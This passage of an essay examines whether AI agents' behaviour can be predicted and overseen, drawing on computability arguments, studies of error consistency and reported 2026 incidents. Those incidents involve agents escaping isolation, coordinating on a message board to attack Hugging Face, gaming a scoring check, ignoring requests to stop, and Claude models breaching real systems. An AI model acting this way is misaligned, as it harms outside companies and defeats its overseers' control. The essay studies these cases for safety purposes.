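Step 2 holds only if the prediction arrives before the decision is due. Step 3 is more doubtful. A reader of Arbital's article objected that people could run all of Deep Blue's computations by hand on paper, and so predict its exact moves without being good at chess. Alan Turing ran his own chess program with pencil and paper because no machine could yet execute it. ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* reports that each move took him more than half an hour, and that he beat a beginner this way and lost to a colleague, Alick Glennie. The program was weak, and Kasparov later beat it in 16 moves, but the method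 would also work for a strong program, given enough time. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so someone who evaluated one position a minute, day and night, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search.

The proof therefore depends on whether the clerk has a time limit. If a clerk with unlimited time and paper counts as able to make the same decisions, then by step 3 the clerk is as smart as any program, and no program can be a superintelligence in Yampolskiy's sense. If the clerk has to keep up with the machine, the proof works, but it now concerns speed as well as intelligence. It shows that nobody can predict all of the system's decisions, unaided, in time to use the predictions. That conclusion is still important, and it is close to Wiener's.

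The most important point for safety is that the argument only rules out predicting all of the agent's decisions. The proof begins with a person who predicts every decision, so it shows that some decisions will escape prediction, but not which ones. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can be certain that Deep Blue will never move its king into check, even if they play far worse than it does. Similarly, a programmer who has not given a coding agent permission to delete files can predict that it won't delete the customer records, even with no idea how it will repair the software.

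Yampolskiy makes a good argument that predicting the outcome is not enough. Infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, he argues, and most of them are unsafe or have harmful side effects. An overseer who can predict that the agent will reach its goal still knows little about the damage it may do on the way. The overseer therefore needs a third kind of forecast, about harmful actions that the agent will not take, even when the agent is certain to succeed.

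He also concedes that his result does not rule out statistical prediction that does better than chance, and he thinks people may learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty". He concludes that AI can never be 100% safe but can be made safer. Few engineers would claim 100% safety for a bridge, so the practical question, which the proof does not address, is how small the remaining risk can be and how well it can be measured.

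Contrary to his rule of thumb, the amount of surprise doesn't seem to grow in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. RandomBlue, for example, plays worse than you, but if your probabilities are well calibrated, so that moves you rate at 5% happen 5% of the time, it will surprise you as often as Deep Blue does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Another argument against prediction comes from the theory of computation, and it doesn't depend on who is smarter. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a tester existed, somebody could write a program that runs the tester on its own code, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". The tester would be wrong about this program whatever it answered.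 In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's behavior, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to harm. They describe a program that does two things in order:

```
run program T on input I
harm humans
```

Suppose a program runs another program, T, and then harms people. If T itself is harmless, the combined program harms people only if T stops. A test that could always determine whether a program would harm people could therefore also determine whether any given T stops, which Turing proved impossible. To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that it must be able to run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain it in every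 case.

The proof correctly rules out a universal test. But engineers only need to know about the particular program they are going to run, as Jaime Sevilla and John Burden point out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is perfectly predictable, despite Rice's theorem. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on whether AI is predictable, add that people build reliable calculators although no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will always behave like one.

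Engineers can go further and design a program so that the property they care about is easy to prove. Here is a simple coding agent:

```
repeat:
    action = model(input)
    if action is "read a file" or "write to the drafts folder":
        carry it out
    otherwise:
        stop
```

This agent will never delete the customer records, which are outside the drafts folder, however complicated the model in the second line is. Only one line acts on the world, and it carries out only two kinds of action, neither of which can touch the records. The model might be able to run any program, and there may be no way to tell whether it will ever return an answer, but the proof doesn't require any understanding of the model. The assumption that a superintelligence can run any program therefore does not by itself invalidate the proof.

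But the guarantee disappears if the programmer adds "run the tests" to the permitted actions. Tests are programs, which the agent may have written, and running them could delete anything. The programmer can recover the guarantee by running the tests on a sealed copy of the project, though this is less convenient. Alfonseca and colleagues think that such restrictions will not work for a superintelligence. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, has succeeded for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, but they argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change needs fewer limits. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that language models with added memory can already, in principle, run any program. They think the burden is on developers to show that they can build a highly intelligent system without this ability, or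 at least one whose harmful actions don't depend on it.

The drafts-folder example also avoids the harder problem of defining harm, because "never deletes these records" is precise enough to prove, unlike "never harms anyone." Alfonseca and colleagues assume that people can state in a programming language what counts as harm. In practice, engineers are likely to have trouble writing that definition long before they run into the halting problem.

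Undecidability also concerns programs that may run for an unlimited time. If a program's inputs are available, one can determine whether it will delete a certain file within its first million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps and checking. This may be slow and expensive, and an agent's inputs may depend on people who have not yet acted, but Turing's proof does not rule it out.

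Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the simple machines of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No general method can identify them. When the paper appeared, nobody knew for certain which five-state machine was the busy beaver, because about 40 candidates had resisted analysis. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. This is consistent with the paper's point that undecidability does not prevent people from answering the question for any given size, but the methods have to become more complicated without limit as the machines grow. The paper also accepts that approximate methods might leave only an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", which most overseers would welcome.

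Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to reach a stronger conclusion about particular systems. They assume that no intelligent agent can know for certain how its own deliberation will turn out before going through it. If there were a simple and reliable test of whether a given agent would act safely, the agent could run the test on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance. They conclude that no such test can exist. They admit that this excludes only certainty, because people can often predict their own choices with high probability, such as that they won't have ice cream for dinner. The argument also fails for the drafts-folder agent, which could know for certain that it won't delete the records because its permissions prevent it from doing so, however it deliberates.

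### Programs with no shortcut

Yampolskiy also cites computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to know its later state is to work through every step in between. A forecaster with the same computer as the system will therefore never finish in time to give a warning.

Wolfram studied this with cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own old value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells have eight possible combinations, so there are 2^8 = 256 such rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation a computer can, and it is irreducible.

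Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether these systems remain unpredictable to somebody who wants less detail. They grouped neighboring cells into blocks, summarised each block as a single coarse cell, and looked for a second rule that would keep the summary accurate:

C(f_A^(T·t) a) = f_B^t C(a)

Here a is the starting row, f_A the original rule, f_B the coarse rule, C the summary, and T the number of original steps in one coarse step. The equation requires that running the original rule for T·t steps and then summarising gives the same row as summarising first and then running the coarse rule for t steps. They found coarse rules for 240 of the 256 rules.

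Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld summarized each group of three cells as a 1 if all three were 1, and otherwise as a 0. The summary follows rule 128, under which a cell stays 1 only if it and both its neighbors are 1, so a solid block of ones loses one cell from each end at every step. We can therefore predict that a solid block of 30 ones will be gone after 15 steps, without computing the random-looking cells around it.

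Their result for rule 110 is more relevant to safety, though they call it trivial. The sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. We can therefore be certain that it will never appear in any later row, even though rule 110 can run any program. A safety guarantee has the same form, since it rules out a particular outcome whatever else happens.

These results don't show that overseers will always find a useful level of detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld could not find a coarse rule for 16 of the automata, and did not know whether the obstacle was their limited computing power or something deeper. Rule 110 was also the only one of the 256 that had been proven irreducible, so their better examples may not have been irreducible. *Prediction* (2010) gives a more encouraging example from physics. The individual paths of the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office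 become unpredictable after a few collisions, yet the temperature of the room is still easy to forecast. But physicists can choose to study temperature because it is predictable, whereas an overseer has to ask whether the customer records are safe, even if there turns out to be no shortcut to the answer.

### Strategies that nobody thought of

To predict what an agent won't do, people need some idea of everything it could do. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the chessboard but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows that it won't reach out and upset the board.

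An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable than its overseer. Yudkowsky notes that a less competent system may search options that people have difficulty exploring, and he thinks most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior are of this type. A coding agent that makes tests pass by rewriting them may be a worse programmer than its overseer, who didn't think of that method. So Vinge's principle gives one reason for unpredictability, and keeping machines less capable than people would not remove the others.

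In the strong form of cognitive uncontainability, people would not recognise the agent's strategy as good even if they saw it. *Strong uncontainability*, another Arbital article, gives the example of asking somebody from the 10th century how to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. If they saw the blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they would not know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

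The strong form is a more serious problem for oversight. An overseer who merely failed to think of a strategy can still see what is wrong with it when the agent submits its plan for approval. Reviewing the plan doesn't help if the overseer can't tell what it would do. Strong uncontainability could also undermine proofs like the one about the drafts folder, which assumes that a single line of the program is the agent's only way to affect the world. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines a tic-tac-toe machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

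How likely this is depends on the domain. *Strong uncontainability* gives human psychology as a plausible case, because it is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often been surprised by how others exploit it. Chemistry is a much less plausible case, because chemists know its rules precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however smart, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The article also argues that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, so it would be strange if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws. This argument seems weaker for physics, which scientists have since tested very thoroughly, than for psychology or for software, where people regularly discover flaws that had gone unnoticed for years.

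People can learn some superhuman strategies by studying them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that had mastered the game by playing against itself. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. But chess has fixed and fully known rules, so this result is weak evidence about domains where people don't know the rules. The grandmasters also had time to study the positions, which they would not have had during a game.

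### Predicting outcomes from goals

People can rule out some outcomes if they know the limits on what an agent can do, even without knowing anything about its goals. To predict which of the remaining outcomes a more capable agent will bring about, they need to know what it is trying to achieve. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict a single turn but is confident of arriving, because they know that the friend wants them to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the roads. If the friend secretly wanted the visitor to miss the flight, the same abilities would make that likely.

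A reader of the essay replied that this is not strange, because every control system works this way. Someone who knows that a thermostat is set to 20°C can predict the room's temperature months ahead, but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The result is predictable because the system selects its actions to produce it, so a prediction based on the wrong setting fails completely.

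Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict the outcome. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that tiny uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so even a superintelligence could not forecast some things far ahead. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. If an agent's success depends on events like these, it may fail however capable it is.

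It is also unclear how people would find out an agent's goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting an agent's behavior from its goal is often circular. If the goal is just a summary of what the agent tends to do, people have to predict its behavior before they can state the goal. If the agent acquires its goal in training, people may misidentify it. Suppose developers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It may learn to solve mazes, or it may learn to prefer red ground and start painting the floor once it has access to red paint. People could be sure of the goal only if engineers had written it directly into the machine, which Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a fantasy for the kinds of system developers now train.

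This is probably too pessimistic about evidence from behavior. Arbital suggests that if a short description fits the results of an agent's past actions, people can infer that it describes the agent's goal and expect similar results in future, as they did with Kasparov. The inference is sound as long as the rival explanations predict the same thing. But a coding agent that aims to repair software and one that aims to make tests pass can have identical records for months. The overseer's forecast would then fail when it mattered, the first time that rewriting the tests was easier than repairing the software.

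Wiener wanted people to be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they really desired. With a trained agent, they also have to find out whether it acquired that purpose and whether it pursues the same purpose on every attempt.

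## Whether AI behaviour is in fact becoming harder to predict

Suppose that a programmer can foresee each action of a coding agent with probability 0.99. That is very good for a single action, but the chance of foreseeing every action in a run of 100 is much lower:

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If a programmer can predict each of an agent's actions independently with probability 0.99, the chance of predicting all 400 actions in an overnight run is about 0.02. An even chance would require a probability of about 0.998 for each action. By this arithmetic, giving agents long tasks makes them unpredictable, even when people understand the individual steps well.

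The calculation assumes that surprises are independent, but they probably cluster. Suppose that on 96 nights out of 100 the job is routine and the programmer foresees every action. On the other four nights, something odd happens early and a quarter of the actions are surprises. The programmer still foresees 99% of all actions, but now foresees a whole 100-action run about 96% of the time.

Agents also correct some of their mistakes. If each action has a 1% chance of introducing an error, but the agent later finds and fixes nine errors out of ten, a run of 100 actions ends without errors about 90% of the time. Overseers mostly need to predict outcomes, while the figure of 0.37 covers only the prediction of actions, and many different sequences of actions lead to the same repaired software.

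The multiplication is a better guide to harm that nobody can undo. If each action has an independent one in 10,000 chance of deleting a file that has no backup, 400 actions together have about a 4% chance of doing so. Whether long runs are harder to predict depends on how errors arise and how often agents recover from them, and researchers have to measure both.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

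In January 2026, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different ones. They ran each model many times on the same task, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one. Variance measures how much the separate attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

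error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose two coding agents each fail two out of ten tests on every run. Agent A always fails the same two, while agent B fails a random pair each time, so each test passes on 80% of agent B's runs. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and error is the average squared distance from 1, then each of agent B's tests has a bias² of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

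| | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

With this scoring, error-incoherence is also the chance that the agent would pass a failed test if it started over. Agent A's failures are easy to foresee but tend to recur when it tries again. Nobody can predict which tests agent B will fail on a given night, but it will usually pass them on a second attempt.

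Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software that were checked by tests, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety. In all of these tasks, the models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

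Models take longer over harder questions, so difficulty could explain the link between length and error-incoherence. To check, the researchers compared longer-than-median attempts with shorter ones at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same average accuracy. This is fairly good evidence that a long attempt is harder to predict than a short one at the same task.

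Cutting runs short would not necessarily make an agent more consistent, since a run may be long because something went wrong early and the model kept trying to recover. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the target, but bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. The paper also includes a survey in which one group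 ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. The survey measures people's impressions, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments.

Models can become more predictable even as their error-incoherence rises, because error-incoherence is the share of total error due to variance, and total error may be falling. Suppose an old model fails half of its tests with an error-incoherence of 0.4, and a new one fails a tenth of them with an error-incoherence of 0.8. The variance is 0.20 for the old model and 0.08 for the new one. With pass-or-fail scoring, variance equals the average Brier score of a forecaster who knows how often the model passes each test but not the result of any given attempt. A lower Brier score means better prediction, so the new model is more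 predictable overall, even though its failures are less coherent.

Averaging several attempts reduces the inconsistent part of an agent's error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If agent B could average four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.16 to 0.04 and its error from 0.20 to 0.08. Agent A's error would stay the same. Actions are harder to average than answers, since an agent can't undo and repeat an action such as sending a message to a customer.

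Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks like theirs, which have a known right answer and, they believe, training goals that matched what people wanted. They worry that if developers train a model towards a badly specified goal, consistent error would come to dominate as the model improves. The models they tested all date from 2025, and the software repairs those models were given were much shorter than the jobs people now give to agents.

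### Forecasting which answers will be right

Even a perfectly consistent model is unpredictable to someone who doesn't know where it fails. People usually find out by trying a few questions and generalising from the answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. The study collected 18,972 such examples from 79 types of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimates.

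The researchers then trained a small language model to imitate these revisions, and used it in place of people to test eight models of the time. They imagined a user who gives a question to the model being tested whenever the estimated chance of a right answer is above some threshold. A threshold of 50% suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 99% suits a user for whom the harm is 99 times the good.

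At the 50% threshold, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the highest score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the 99% threshold, it had the lowest. Vafa and colleagues use an example to explain how a more capable model can do worse. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but, contrary to what people would expect, not basic calculus. A user who tries the first will give it only arithmetic. A user who sees the second solve an advanced problem may conclude that it can do all mathematics, and will then rely on its wrong answers to basic calculus problems.

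The evidence on costly mistakes is only suggestive. At the 99% threshold, scores ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model, and these were estimates from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The simulated human judgements also relied on a single previous answer, while real users see many. The models are now old, but the explanation still applies to any system whose pattern of strengths differs from a person's.

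A program might predict a model's performance better than a person can, since it can learn from thousands of the model's past successes and failures. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) built *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for such programs, which they call assessors. Before a particular model sees a question, an assessor reads it and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The team trained 12 simple assessors for each of 41 models, giving 492 assessor-model pairs.

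Most of the assessors did little better than chance, and some did worse. One measure is how often an assessor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. Only a few scores came close to 0.7.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured how many questions a user could safely hand over to a model. The user picks an acceptable error rate, and the assessor rejects the riskiest questions until the model's error rate on the rest falls below it. At an acceptable error rate of 20%, the best pairs kept a good share of the questions. At 10% the share dropped sharply, and below 5% it was close to zero for every pair. The assessors did even worse when the researchers trained them on one set of questions and tested them on another, as happens when someone gives an agent a new kind of job.

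These results probably understate what assessors can do, because the programs used only the wording of the question and Pacchiardi and colleagues offered them as baselines for others to beat. They also cite more encouraging work, including a study in which assessors predicted results on more than 100 tasks more accurately than the language models' own confidence did. But in another study they cite, people could not reliably anticipate the failures of a software engineering agent.

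### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Forecasts of AI models' overall performance have been much better than forecasts of single answers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes scaling laws, which relate a language model's average error at predicting text to the model's size, the amount of training data and the computing power used. As developers increase all three together, the error falls along a smooth curve that holds over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore estimate a large model's average error before paying to train it.

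Particular abilities did not follow such a curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion version got 8%, and the 175-billion version got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than any one day.

Some of these jumps may come from the same multiplication as the 0.37 at the start. If a task requires ten correct steps, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Steady progress on the steps then looks like a sudden ability to do the task. Someone who measured the steps could have predicted the jump, but only if they knew which task to look at.

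Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can type anything into a language model, so some of its abilities stay unknown until somebody asks for them. For example, the makers of a fantasy game adapted GPT-3 for role-playing, and players found that they could get it to discuss any subject.

METR's time horizons are a more recent example of an average that follows a fairly regular trend. A company can use such trends to estimate when its agents will be able to do a week's work, but not to predict what an agent will do in that week if the task turns out to be impossible.

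### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards to measure their full ability, and meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

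Much of the early commentary treated this as a case of agents following instructions too literally. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, quoted in Fortune (2026), said the agents had pursued the goal OpenAI set, but by unexpected means. Justin Cappos, in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, said that models pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to. If so, the agents' aim was foreseeable, although their method was new.

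Later evidence makes the agents' aim look less simple. METR found that some agents ran experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and information that might be useful to the group. Cheating on an assigned test is an old problem, but a forecaster who expected each agent to maximise its own score would not have expected agents to sacrifice it.

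The agents' motive for the attack was also surprising. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task in the test. They kept going because they believed that the scoring program would also check whether they had obtained the answer in the intended way, though OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers. Someone who knew the real scoring rule, and correctly assumed that the agents wanted a high score, would have expected them to submit the answer and stop. To predict what an agent will do, an overseer needs to know its beliefs, including the mistaken ones, as well as its goal.

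There had been warnings. In May an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and later that month an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the same kind of test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. The company repaired the affected system in early July, but the leaders responsible for the response did not yet understand why the message board mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents rebuilt the board the next day.

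OpenAI could probably also have predicted from the tasks that agents stuck on impossible ones would try to cheat, and where the cheating would be concentrated. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies.

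It is less clear that anybody could have predicted the scale. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system and serious forms of unauthorized communication had both become more common during the training of the model mainly responsible. But it found these trends by searching old records with monitoring tools it had improved using what it learned from the incident. Knowing what to look for makes a search much easier, so although the evidence existed, an ordinary review might not have found it.

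METR's account has limits too. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their remit covered only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

### When agents influence one another

Tests of a single agent may be a poor guide to what it does in a group. If 1,200 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 would join, and the chance of 700 joining would be practically zero. The agents at OpenAI were not independent, because they read one another's messages. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% quickly joined the attack, although agents recognised that it was outside their task.

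In one example OpenAI gives, an agent paused before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents.

In one respect this influence made the agents easier to predict. Once the attack was under way, a forecaster who knew only that an agent was on the message board could predict that it would join and be right nine times out of ten. But a forecaster who had only tested the same model alone would have had no reason to expect it to join. Influence between agents turns many small, separate risks into one large, all-or-nothing risk, and an average taken from separate runs does not show this.

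The attack also fits poorly with the idea that capable agents fail mostly by being inconsistent. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unintended result, although they got in one another's way and some ignored requests to stop. Their behaviour is closer to the case that worried Hägele and colleagues, in which a model learns the wrong goal from its training and pursues it consistently.

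### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and each model worked alone.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target of its exercise. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

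The setting was the main thing nobody had foreseen. Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no solution within the permitted limits. It blames two tendencies that it already knew about, recklessness in pursuit of a task and a habit of interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It had described milder cases in documents published with earlier models, but its checks before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. The type of failure was therefore predictable, but predicting its severity would have required a test that nobody had thought to run.

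Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorized actions on real systems, so the setup error doesn't fully explain this behaviour.

Anthropic also reran its models from various points in the recorded incidents, which shows how consistent their behaviour was. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original incident, an internal research model ended its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the reruns. Anthropic concluded that the good result may have been luck. An overseer who had seen only the original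 run would have trusted that model too much, for the same reason that the programmer can learn little about agent B from one good night.

### Longer runs, abler models and more of them

None of this evidence directly measures whether AI behavior is becoming harder to predict. A direct test would have the same forecasters predict successive generations of models on the same tasks. On a fixed set of tasks, models probably become easier to predict as they improve, because if a model succeeds 99 times out of 100, a forecaster who always predicts success will rarely be wrong. But people give newer models longer tasks and more permissions, and they run more agents at once.

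OpenAI's incident provides some evidence about the effect of longer runs. The company had given its agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its customers can use. According to OpenAI, the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and end up on the message board. Because OpenAI chose the limits, this comparison avoids the problem that a run may be long because it is already going badly. But it doesn't show that each step became less predictable, since a small, constant risk at every step would produce the same pattern.

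The conditions under which a model runs can matter even more. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. It found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. People choose a model's permissions and safeguards, so part of the unpredictability came from how OpenAI ran the test. The figure is a best case and comes from the company whose product it favours, but even a much smaller effect would be important.

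Greater capability alone does not seem to make misconduct more likely. The model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran the same test and played a much smaller part. Anthropic's internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but more likely to test whether its surroundings were real. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their lower rate may not carry over to real systems.

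Greater capability widens the range of things an agent might do. The same tendency that once led a model to look up an answer on a public website can now lead it through several companies' computers. OpenAI's agents used software weaknesses that its own security staff did not know about. This is a practical version of Vinge's principle, because OpenAI could have foreseen an attempt to cheat without being able to list the ways it might succeed.

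Rare behaviour is also more likely to appear as the number of runs grows. Anthropic found its first three incidents, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. That is roughly one run in 23,500. The rate mixes different models and tasks and depends on a setup error, so it is only an illustration. At that rate, a team that had done 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of never having seen such an incident, and might reasonably have called the models safe. A company that did ten million runs would expect about 425 such runs.

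## Whether people can act in time

An overseer who did not foresee what an agent would do may still be able to stop it. Wiener's point about time scales then becomes a condition that people can check with a clock. An intervention prevents harm only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_act < t_harm

Here t_notice is the time from the start of the dangerous action until somebody notices a sign of it. The time that person then needs to work out what is happening and what would stop it is t_understand, and t_act is the time the remedy takes to work. The fourth time, t_harm, is the time from the start of the action until nobody can undo the damage. People can act in time only if the first three add up to less than t_harm. Nothing would change if everything sped up equally (Sandberg, 2018), but machines have sped up while people have not.

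Suppose that one night the coding agent makes a bad edit at 3 a.m. while the programmer sleeps. On another night it deletes the folder with the only copy of the customer records, and this time an alarm goes off. With invented but plausible times, the two nights compare like this:

| | Bad edit, no alarm | Deletion without a backup, alarm on |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 6 hours | 2 minutes |
| Understand | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
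| Act | 1 minute | 10 seconds |
| Total | 6 hours 21 minutes | 7 minutes 10 seconds |
| Time until nobody can undo it | 10 hours, when the company releases the new version | Under 1 second |

The programmer who reacted within minutes is too late, even though the one who slept until morning is in time. Faster reactions would not save the records, because halving all three times still leaves more than three minutes, and the programmer has one second. A system that kept deleted files for a week would save them by giving the programmer seven days to act.

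Oversight does not always require a person to notice, understand and act on a problem before it causes harm. If pausing a system is safe, a person can pause it first and understand the problem later. If harm builds up gradually, a late intervention still prevents some of it. Financial markets provide well-documented examples of both.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), released their joint findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary.

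At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program set its selling rate at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size, using manual trades and programs that considered price, had taken the company more than five hours.

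High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began to resell them. Their trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster. The price fell by about 3% in four minutes. The high-frequency programs then passed contracts among themselves, trading more than 27,000 in 14 seconds while buying only about 200 more than they sold. At about the same time, the price fell another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

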